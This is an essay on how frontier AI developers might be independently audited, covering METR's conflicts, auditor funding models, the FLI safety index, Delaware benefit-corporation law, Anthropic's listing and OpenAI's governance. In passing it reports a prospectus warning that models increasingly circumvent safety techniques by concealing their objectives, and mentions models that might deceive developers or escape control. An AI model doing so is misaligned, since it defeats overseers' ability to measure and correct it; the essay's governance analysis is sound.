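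The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September, also includes independent audits as one of four layers of protection, alongside controls on models, internal monitoring and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", and leaves room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

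As Anthropic describes the accord, companies pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge with a firm it chose, pays and can dismiss. An auditor of the accord would need a definition of "independent" to judge whether a company had broken the pledge.

OpenAI had already taken part in METR's pilot study early in 2026, in which every participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The accord turns OpenAI's existing practice of using outside auditors into a public promise, but leaves the company free to choose them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. That depends partly on whether the evaluator can afford to report what she finds.

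### The case against METR

Amodei proposed METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the role to that of bank supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published that September, Gyges (2026) replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any power METR has.

The essay begins with personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant would have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she audited. Gyges thinks accountants' rules would require METR to decline the work, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. This is practical, and METR could do it without Anthropic's agreement. Until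 it does, readers won't know how many of its assessors have such ties.

METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. METR needs some of this access to test the models, just as an accountant needs access to a company's ledgers, so that part isn't a gift. Free use for METR's own research is different, because METR would otherwise have to pay for it and Anthropic could take it away.

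The other part concerns Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, supported the organisation from which METR later separated. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this is unproven. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even if the RAND money is part of that total, it makes up only about a seventh.

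Gyges also complains that METR is too small, since it had about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. METR can now use the new money to hire more people, and auditors are always far fewer than the staff they audit because they work from samples. Six embedded evaluators could check a handful of important claims each quarter, but they could not monitor everything Anthropic does, as the comparison with bank supervisors roughly implies they should.

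The most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a plant in Gujarat could not replace an auditor whose readings it disliked. METR has criticised Anthropic anyway, and it disclosed that the company had removed most of METR's best evidence from a report. That record is reassuring about METR's staff, but we can't tell from it what they would do if a finding threatened to delay an important release.

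Nine days after Gyges's essay, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself, raised a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which does not address Gyges's charges. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She argues that the evidence about risk needs to be public so that researchers can develop standards.

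If Cotra is right, even a government inspector with no ties to the industry could offer only an opinion on some of the most important questions. Bank supervisors have rules on how much capital a bank must hold, but there is no comparable rule for a model that might deceive its developer. But this lack of standards makes Gyges's concern more pressing. A biased auditor applying clear criteria has to misstate a fact, which someone else can catch, but without such criteria she can reach a convenient conclusion in good faith.

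Replacing METR might not solve the problem either. METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published a letter in November saying developers should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman examined the members and found that many of them share people and funders. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, for example, and the head of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

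Some of this overlap is inevitable in a new field where few people have the skills. Accounting has the same problem and partly addresses it with a waiting period. In the United States, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if one of the company's most senior finance executives worked on the company's audit as a member of that firm within the past year. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule for people moving in either direction between evaluators and developers. It would stop someone from assessing a company one month and joining it the next, though it would not address friendships.

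### Four ways to pay

The source of an auditor's fee and the person who chooses her are separate matters, although proposals for reform often treat them as one:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays | The company | It can start at once | The auditor may lose the client by reporting bad news |
| Developers pay into a pooled fund | The fund's managers, if the developers let them | No single developer pays the auditor | Large contributors can threaten to leave |
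| Developers pay a compulsory levy | Whoever the law names | Developers cannot withhold the money | It needs legislation |
| The government appoints the auditor | A public body | The developer cannot dismiss her | The government may lack expertise or have interests of its own |

A pooled fund is the easiest improvement, because developers could set one up without waiting for a law. It would do little good if each developer could still pick its evaluator and have the fund pay. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about the factories in Gujarat. The fund would also be vulnerable if one developer supplied most of the money. If a company that provided 60 per cent of the budget withdrew after a critical report, the fund would have to dismiss more than half of its evaluators or find another donor.

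A levy removes that threat. Suppose developers together earned $200 billion a year and had to pay 0.1 per cent of it. The levy would raise $200 million a year, the same as Anthropic's planned $1 billion spread over five years, but from the whole industry. Similarly, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, while choosing its own inspectors.

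After the Enron scandal, Congress only partly reformed financial auditing. It created an independent board to oversee the auditors of listed companies, which fund the board through a compulsory fee. But each company still picks and pays its own auditor. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out of the law.

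Government appointment can fail too. In England, a national body appoints the auditors of nearly all local councils and other local public bodies, and sets their fees. Auditors had finished about 1 per cent of the audits by the deadline for the 2022–23 accounts. Low fees, which had made the work unattractive, were one of several causes, along with a shortage of auditors and more demanding standards. The Gujarat experiment avoided the fee problem by paying enough to cover the work, and more auditors volunteered than it needed.

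A government may also not be neutral about AI. The same administration that signed the accord wants American developers to move quickly, and armed forces buy the developers' models. A public body that appoints auditors would need some protection from ministers, such as fixed terms for its members and funding from the levy.

Investors, rather than the developer, could pay the auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same companies was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. However, investors care mainly about losses to the company, and a catastrophe could do far more harm to everyone else.

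Combining a levy with the Gujarat method is probably the best arrangement for promises that an auditor can check against records. A public body would keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each developer by lottery and pay a fixed fee from the levy. A second evaluator would repeat some of the tests without warning. The arrangement would be harder to run than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because far fewer organisations can assess advanced AI. If only four were qualified and two had conflicts with a particular developer, the lottery would have only two to choose from, but the developer still could not pick the more lenient one.

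### Ratings made from outside

An assessor who takes no money from developers and needs no access from them can criticise them without risking either. But she has to work from what they choose to reveal. Investors have long dealt with this limitation in ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record, largely from published information and questionnaires.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings of six prominent agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By comparison, the credit ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's had a correlation of 0.92. An investor looking for the most responsible companies could therefore get very different lists from different agencies.

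The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out why they disagreed. Differences in measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence. One agency might judge a company's treatment of its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue. Differences in scope accounted for 38 per cent, because some agencies counted things that others left out. Only 6 per cent came from the weights they gave to each category. The researchers also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to score it well in individual categories.

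Persistent disagreement between ratings means that at least some of them are poor guides to what investors think they measure. It also weakens the incentive to improve, because a company with a bad score from one agency can quote a better one from another. Agreement would not prove the ratings right, however, since the credit rating agencies agreed closely about many mortgage securities that failed in 2008.

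The best-known rating of this kind for AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, where 2.0 is a C and 3.0 is a B.

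| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

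Anthropic came first in five of the six areas. OpenAI came first in the sixth, risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. All nine companies did better on information sharing than on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. This gap is plausible because publishing information is easier than working out how to control such AI.

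Small differences in the scores should not carry much weight. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score was 0.02 points too low. If all seven experts graded every area, one expert marking OpenAI a step higher throughout would have raised its average by about 0.04. Because the individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell whether the experts nearly agreed or differed as much as the ESG agencies do.

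The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but the survey also lets companies report good practices they haven't published, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. A developer could have excellent safeguards and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. One of the seven experts is the president of Encode, an advocacy group whose staff member Nathan Calvin has publicly criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these people depends on a developer for access, but they have opinions about how developers should behave. An auditor would have to set such opinions aside and apply the agreed criteria.

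The index is more useful for showing what companies have not published. An outsider can establish that a company has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and inside access would not change that finding. The experts also looked at whether developers let outsiders review their safety evaluations and test their models before release, so a company can improve its grade by giving an outside evaluator access that the index's experts lack.

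## What public benefit corporation law requires

Outside raters depend on what a developer chooses to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so they are also legally required to report on the public good they do. But Delaware law lets each company choose how to measure that good, and requires it to share the results only with its stockholders.

### Delaware's rules

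A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such. The effect can be artistic, medical, scientific or of many other kinds, and the law sets no minimum size. In its 2021 certificate, Anthropic promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) reports that by 2024 the wording had become "for the long term benefit of humanity", but neither version gives an auditor a reliable criterion.

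The directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The law does not set how much weight each should get. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, 2026), Gadinis uses the 2022 sale of Twitter to show the difference this duty makes. Elon Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have considered other interests as well as the price.

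Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a student-loan company, was running short of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted financing from two existing lenders. The deal allowed the lenders to raise their stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not tested the market properly. Directors who sell control of a conventional company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that this rule does not bind PBC directors, because they must also balance other interests.

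The court then dismissed the case under a provision that protects PBC directors. As Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, a director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The court read the last phrase as excluding only corporate waste, so only a nearly indefensible decision would fail that part of the test. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested, and they complained only about the price. The ruling therefore gives no example of a board that cared too little about its public benefit, and the law firm Weil notes that cases on PBC directors' duties remain scarce.

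An auditor could check part of this standard. In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026) advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three interests. If a developer's directors discussed the danger to the public before they approved a model, the minutes should show it, and an auditor could confirm that none of them had a conflict of interest. The auditor could not conclude that they had given the danger enough weight, because the law does not define how much weight is enough.

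The reporting duty comes next. At least once every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement has four required parts:

- the objectives that the board has set;
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success;
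- an assessment of that success.

This is a sensible outline for an auditable report, except that the board writes the criteria. Suppose a developer's objective is to prevent misuse of its models. It adopts its own test of forbidden requests as the standard, reports that its filter blocked 97 per cent of them, and concludes that it is doing well. The statement has all four parts even if the test was easy. Two years later, the developer could replace the test with one that its new filter passes more easily. Unlike the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the law does not require it to keep the same standard or recalculate the earlier figure.

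Delaware allows, but does not require, a company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws to make it report more often, publish the statement, use a third party's standard, or obtain periodic certification from a third party. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report goes beyond the legal minimum because it is public and due to appear every year.

Only stockholders can enforce the duty to balance. Directors owe no duty to anyone else on account of the public benefit, so a person harmed by an AI model would need other grounds to sue. To sue over balancing, stockholders must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. The law sets no similar threshold for suits over a missing statement.

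### The model law and B Lab's certification

More than 40 American states have some form of benefit corporation law, and many follow a model statute promoted by B Lab, a non-profit. B Lab also certifies companies that meet its standards as "B Corps", whatever their legal form. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* points out that people often confuse this certification with benefit corporation status, which is a legal form.

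| | Delaware PBC | Model benefit corporation law | B Lab certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A specific benefit that the company names | A material positive effect on society and the environment as a whole | Minimum standards on seven topics |
| Who writes the standard | The board, unless it opts for a third party's | An independent third party that the company chooses | B Lab |
| Report | To stockholders, at least every two years | To shareholders and the public, every year | To B Lab, for certification |
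| Outside check | Optional | Not required | Required |
| Main sanction | A suit by stockholders | A suit by shareholders, without damages | Loss of the certificate |

The model law is more useful to an auditor than Delaware's because someone other than the company writes the standard and the public can read the result. But the company still chooses the standard and grades itself against it, so a company with good labour practices and poor environmental ones could look for a standard that emphasises labour.

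Until 2025, a company needed 80 points out of 200 for B Lab's certification and could make up for a poor score on one subject with a good score on another. The revised standards set minimum requirements on each of seven topics, including climate action, human rights and fair work. B Lab has moved from adding up benefits and harms towards setting limits, which is also the better method for catastrophic risk. However, catastrophic risk from a company's products is not one of the seven topics, so the public would learn little from a B Corp certificate about whether an AI developer keeps its safety commitments.

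Many companies may also ignore a legal duty to report when no one enforces it. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than 10 per cent of the benefit corporations he examined had produced the report they owed. Many benefit corporations at that time were new and very small, so the rate is a poor guide to what a company the size of Anthropic will do.

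Researchers have trouble counting the companies that owe a report. The Grunin Center, part of New York University's law school, could verify figures for only 13 jurisdictions, which together had close to 7,000 benefit corporations. Colorado listed 3,057, but only about 1,000 of them were in good standing in April 2026. If 300 Colorado companies had filed reports, the compliance rate would be about 10 per cent if every listed company were counted, or 30 per cent if only those in good standing were. The Center found no complete public list for Delaware. Delaware companies also need not make their statements public, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies owe a statement or how many have produced one.

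### Anthropic after its listing

According to Anthropic (2026), it completed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026. The company and some existing stockholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion.

Anthropic's Nasdaq listing greatly reduced the stake that stockholders need to sue its directors for failing to balance the interests the law requires them to consider. Before the listing, stockholders needed 2 per cent of the company, which was worth about $19 billion in May, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. A group of stockholders now needs only $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,100 at the offering price. They would still have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a decision that no sensible person would approve.

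The new investors have even less influence through voting. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each but never more than 49.9 per cent of the vote in total. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1 per cent on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders would keep this vote even if they gave away 98 per cent of their shares. If most of them cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share lapses once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days.

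The founders' vote does not extend to the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. Anthropic set up the Trust because it thought that being a PBC was not enough. As Anthropic explained in 2023, the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no economic rights and no expiry date. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of its prospectus before the sale, states that the directors whom the Trust generally has authority to elect and remove will be a majority of the board. The details, as the Associated Press reports them, weaken that majority:

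| Seats | Who fills them | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust | Nobody |
| 3 | Stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1 per cent of the vote | Nobody, if the founders agree among themselves |
| 1 | The Trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control |

The nominating committee must also consent before the Trust can remove the seventh director. If the founders and trustees disagreed about releasing a dangerous model, the Trust could replace three directors on its own but might not be able to replace a fourth. Gadinis adds that the trustees cannot make the company's everyday decisions and would have to go through the effort of removing directors instead. This is a slow remedy if the release is a week away. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company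 decisions, but the powers Anthropic described in 2023 were to elect directors and receive notice of certain major changes.

Four of the Trust's five seats were occupied when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Trustees without a background in AI safety can still use an auditor's findings, and arguably need them more.

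The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should be able to get the information an auditor would want. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust, describes how it works. Trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, although the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The company can enforce the Trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The paper describes no such right for the public, which the Trust exists to protect.

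A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe and say the required majority grows over time. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such mechanism in the certificate as it stood before the listing and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. To confirm the Trust's independence, an auditor would have to start with that agreement.

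The prospectus makes few firm promises about safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but will take other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does the same. Gadinis points to a pledge to keep Claude free of advertising, which an outsider can check by using it. Anthropic has also put the promised 5 per cent of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund.

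Much of the rest of the filing consists of warnings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. One risk directly relevant to auditors is that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The warning is useful, but it does not commit Anthropic to stop if its measurements become unreliable. It may also protect the company, since investors cannot easily complain about a danger the company disclosed in its prospectus.

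It is also unclear who at Anthropic would decide to hold back a model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to refer such decisions to the board. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's delay of its Mythos-class models is evidence that it can hold back a release, but the delay came before it had public stockholders.

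### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI, by contrast, began as a non-profit and later added a commercial arm that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 the commercial arm became a PBC and dropped the cap. When the conversion closed, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the new company and Microsoft held 27 per cent.

A special class of shares lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the company, whatever the size of its stake. Formally, this gives it more control over the company's board than Anthropic's Trust has over Anthropic's. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

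The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, obtained these and other conditions before they agreed not to oppose the conversion. At least once a year, OpenAI must publish a report showing progress towards its mission. The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a material reduction in its own rights. The attorneys general are also entitled to regular discussions of the foundation's progress.

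These conditions go further than Delaware's ordinary rules, because the report is annual and public, and the attorneys general receive 21 days' notice of major changes. But the Grunin Center notes that the agreement names no metrics for the report, no method of choosing them and no external benchmark. OpenAI could report the number of people who use ChatGPT one year and its spending on medical research the next, and each might count as progress. The notice also does not itself give the attorneys general power to block a change, and what they could do in those 21 days depends on state law.

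Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. This weakens the committee's power in practice, because it has to find out about a problem and then choose to overrule him. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced the overlap a little. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

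The agreement might also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The Grunin Center suspects that OpenAI received so much scrutiny because of its size and visibility. A smaller AI developer that drifted from its stated benefit would probably not draw scrutiny from two attorneys general.

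### Disclosure and discretion

Gadinis expects a stock market listing to make Anthropic more open. A public company has to answer questions from many investors and analysts, and he thinks Anthropic will do so partly because securities law requires disclosure and partly because it wants investors' trust. Aprill complains that outsiders can hardly tell how well a company is governed because it doesn't have to publish much. If Gadinis is right, that complaint should apply less to Anthropic after it lists.

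Some of Anthropic's statements also have consequences under securities law that a safety framework lacks. The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in the offering sue the company over a material false statement in the documents it filed for the sale, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. A separate law protects many companies' honest forecasts from such suits, but it does not cover initial public offerings. If Anthropic had falsely stated in those documents that it tests every model before release, it could be liable.

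This protection covers only investors' losses. If the false statement about testing came to light and the share price did not fall, investors would have little to recover, however much danger the untested model had posed to everyone else. The law also punishes specific falsehoods more readily than vague ones. Promising to test every model carries a legal risk that promising "responsible development" mostly avoids, so companies' lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording that an auditor can't use.

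Other scholars doubt that more information will limit what directors do. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced their work helps humanity that they may not ask the right questions about how to measure it. The law would not correct them, because the board chooses the standards in the periodic statement and the duty to balance leaves it free to decide how much the results should count.

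Two PBCs can reach opposite decisions under the same law. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon every lawful use of its models, because it wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own agreement, arguing that it contained stronger safeguards and that a good future requires AI developers to work closely with governments. The Grunin Center concludes that the legal form did not constrain the companies in this case. One dispute can't show that it never would, and the two companies have different stated missions. But each decision can be defended as serving humanity, which suggests that the stated benefit may be a poor criterion for an audit.

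The two views are compatible, because Gadinis writes mainly about what companies will disclose, and the sceptics about what directors may decide. A public listing should give auditors more statements to check without making the standards behind them stricter.

Under Delaware's optional rules, Anthropic could adopt a bylaw that requires a yearly public statement, measured against a third party's safety standard and certified by an outsider. The directors could still decide how much weight to give the results, but they could no longer choose an easier measure each time. No suitable standard for AI safety exists yet, so somebody would have to write one first. The bylaw should then be easy to adopt, since the founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote would normally be enough to pass it.

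## Attaching rewards and penalties to the audited result

A certified yearly statement would let investors see whether a developer had met its safety standard, but somebody would still have to act on it. The best evidence on whether publication alone changes behaviour comes from American mining. In 2010 Congress required some mine owners to republish safety figures that were already public.

### Mine safety in financial reports

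Federal inspectors issue a citation when a mine breaks a safety rule. Their agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, publishes citation and injury records on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act requires mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include these figures in their financial reports. They must also file a separate notice when an inspector issues an imminent-danger order.

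Hans Christensen of the University of Chicago and three colleagues compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the new rule reduced citations by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. Productivity fell by 0.9 per cent relative to the comparison mines. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the study covered 151 registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection, so a drop in inspections would not explain the fall in citations.

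The mines were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and a disaster in 2010 may also have affected their safety. That April, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which belonged to a listed company. Disasters can make mines safer without any new disclosure. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80 per cent in the second year after a disaster. The comparison group removes any effect that all owners shared. But if the explosion alarmed listed companies more than private ones, the estimated effect of disclosure includes some of the improvement that the explosion caused.

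Investors' reactions support the disclosure explanation. When a company reported an imminent-danger order to the SEC, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. The typical share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Investors apparently read the financial filings but overlooked the website.

An AI developer's safety figures might not have the same effect. Government inspectors apply the same rules to every mine, but each developer writes its own safety framework. Investors also have a financial reason to dislike an imminent-danger order, because the company must withdraw miners from the affected area. If an auditor reported that a developer had used 8 per cent of its research compute for safety instead of the promised 10, some investors might be pleased that more had gone into products.

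In *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Christensen warns that companies subject to a disclosure mandate may leave the most dangerous mines to owners who need not report. Published injury figures would then fall while injuries rose at mines outside the mandate. A rule that covered only listed AI developers could similarly push risky work towards private or foreign ones.

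### Payment by results at Peterborough prison

A government can also pay directly for a social result. In a social impact bond, investors fund a programme, and a public body repays them with a return only if the programme reaches its target. The first one began in 2010 at Peterborough prison in England. Seventeen investors, mainly charitable foundations, provided £5 million for a service that supported men for up to 12 months after their release from sentences of less than a year.

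The Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* sets out when investors would be paid. The outcome measured was the number of reconvictions in the year after release, compared with the number among similar men leaving other prisons. Investors would receive an early payment if reconvictions fell by 10 per cent in any one group of about 1,000 men. Otherwise they would be paid at the end if reconvictions fell by at least 7.5 per cent across all the groups.

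The independent assessors Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014), in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, matched 936 men from Peterborough with 9,360 from other prisons, using their ages, criminal records and other recorded characteristics. The Peterborough men had 142 reconvictions per 100 men and the comparison group had 155, as Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond reduces reoffending but makes no payout yet* (2014) reported. This 8.4 per cent reduction was too small for early payment, and the second group's 9.7 per cent reduction was also slightly too small. The reduction across both groups was 9.0 per cent, which beat the final target. Investors got their money back with a return of just over 3 per cent a year, according to Pioneers Post's *Peterborough social impact bond investors see 3% interest* (2017).

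The contract made some obvious forms of gaming difficult. Disley (2011) explains that the result covered every eligible man, whether or not he used the service, so staff could not improve it by choosing easy cases. The contract also counted each reconviction, not just whether a man had reoffended, which gave staff a reason to help the men most likely to return to crime. The ministry capped the total payment to protect itself.

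The weakest part was the comparison group, because matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. In a trial run of the method on men released in 2008, before the service existed, Peterborough's men averaged 1.64 reconvictions and the matched group 1.71. That gap of about 4 per cent may be chance. If it was real and persisted, nearly half of the 9 per cent reduction was not due to the service. Analysts had also chosen the 7.5 per cent target for 3,000 men in total, but a national probation reform ended payment by results after two groups. With fewer men, chance had more influence on the final figure than the analysts had planned.

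### Results that are common enough to pay for

Peterborough's first group had more than 1,300 reconvictions, and the ministry judged that a fall of less than 10 per cent in a group of that size could too easily be luck. Serious AI incidents are much rarer. If a developer's underlying rate stayed at four incidents a year, it would still have a 24 per cent chance of two or fewer in the next year, so a bond that paid for halving the number from four to two would often reward luck. The number of catastrophes would almost always be zero, so a bond tied to it would almost always pay investors, whether or not the precautions worked.

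Payment by results could work for harms that happen every day. A buyer might pay for fewer misleading answers per million conversations, or for fewer unauthorised actions by AI agents. It might also pay for faster repair of jailbreaks that outsiders report, although speed of repair is an output rather than an outcome. The developer could provide a better comparison group than Peterborough had by withholding a new safeguard from a random 1 per cent of ordinary sessions. The ministry considered a randomised trial at Peterborough but found no support for denying eligible men the service. The objection to withholding protection is much stronger for a filter against biological weapons, so the method suits minor harms best.

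Measuring outcomes can also take too long. Peterborough's investors expected to wait three to four years for a first payment, and the assessors needed 11 months to agree on the sample and obtain the data. An AI developer would have replaced its model by then. Paying for the share of compute spent on safety avoids the delay, because the logs are available at once, but it rewards effort whether or not the model becomes safer.

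### Bonuses, escrow, insurance and contracts

Many companies already tie executive pay to safety. The board pays a bonus if the company reaches a safety target, and its own compensation committee usually decides whether the target was met, using figures from the managers. Microsoft began basing part of its senior leaders' pay on cybersecurity in 2024. Managers can game such a bonus by proposing easy targets or discouraging staff from reporting incidents. The measure can also miss the danger. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, paid executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year the rig exploded and killed 11 people. Its injury statistics had been good, and it called 2010 its best year for safety.

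An AI developer could base a safety bonus on an outside auditor's finding and withhold the money for several years in case problems emerge. But as in the multitask model, the safety bonus competes with the reward for revenue. An executive with $500 million in company shares loses $5 million if a delayed release lowers the share price by 1 per cent, and a $1 million safety bonus would not make up for that loss.

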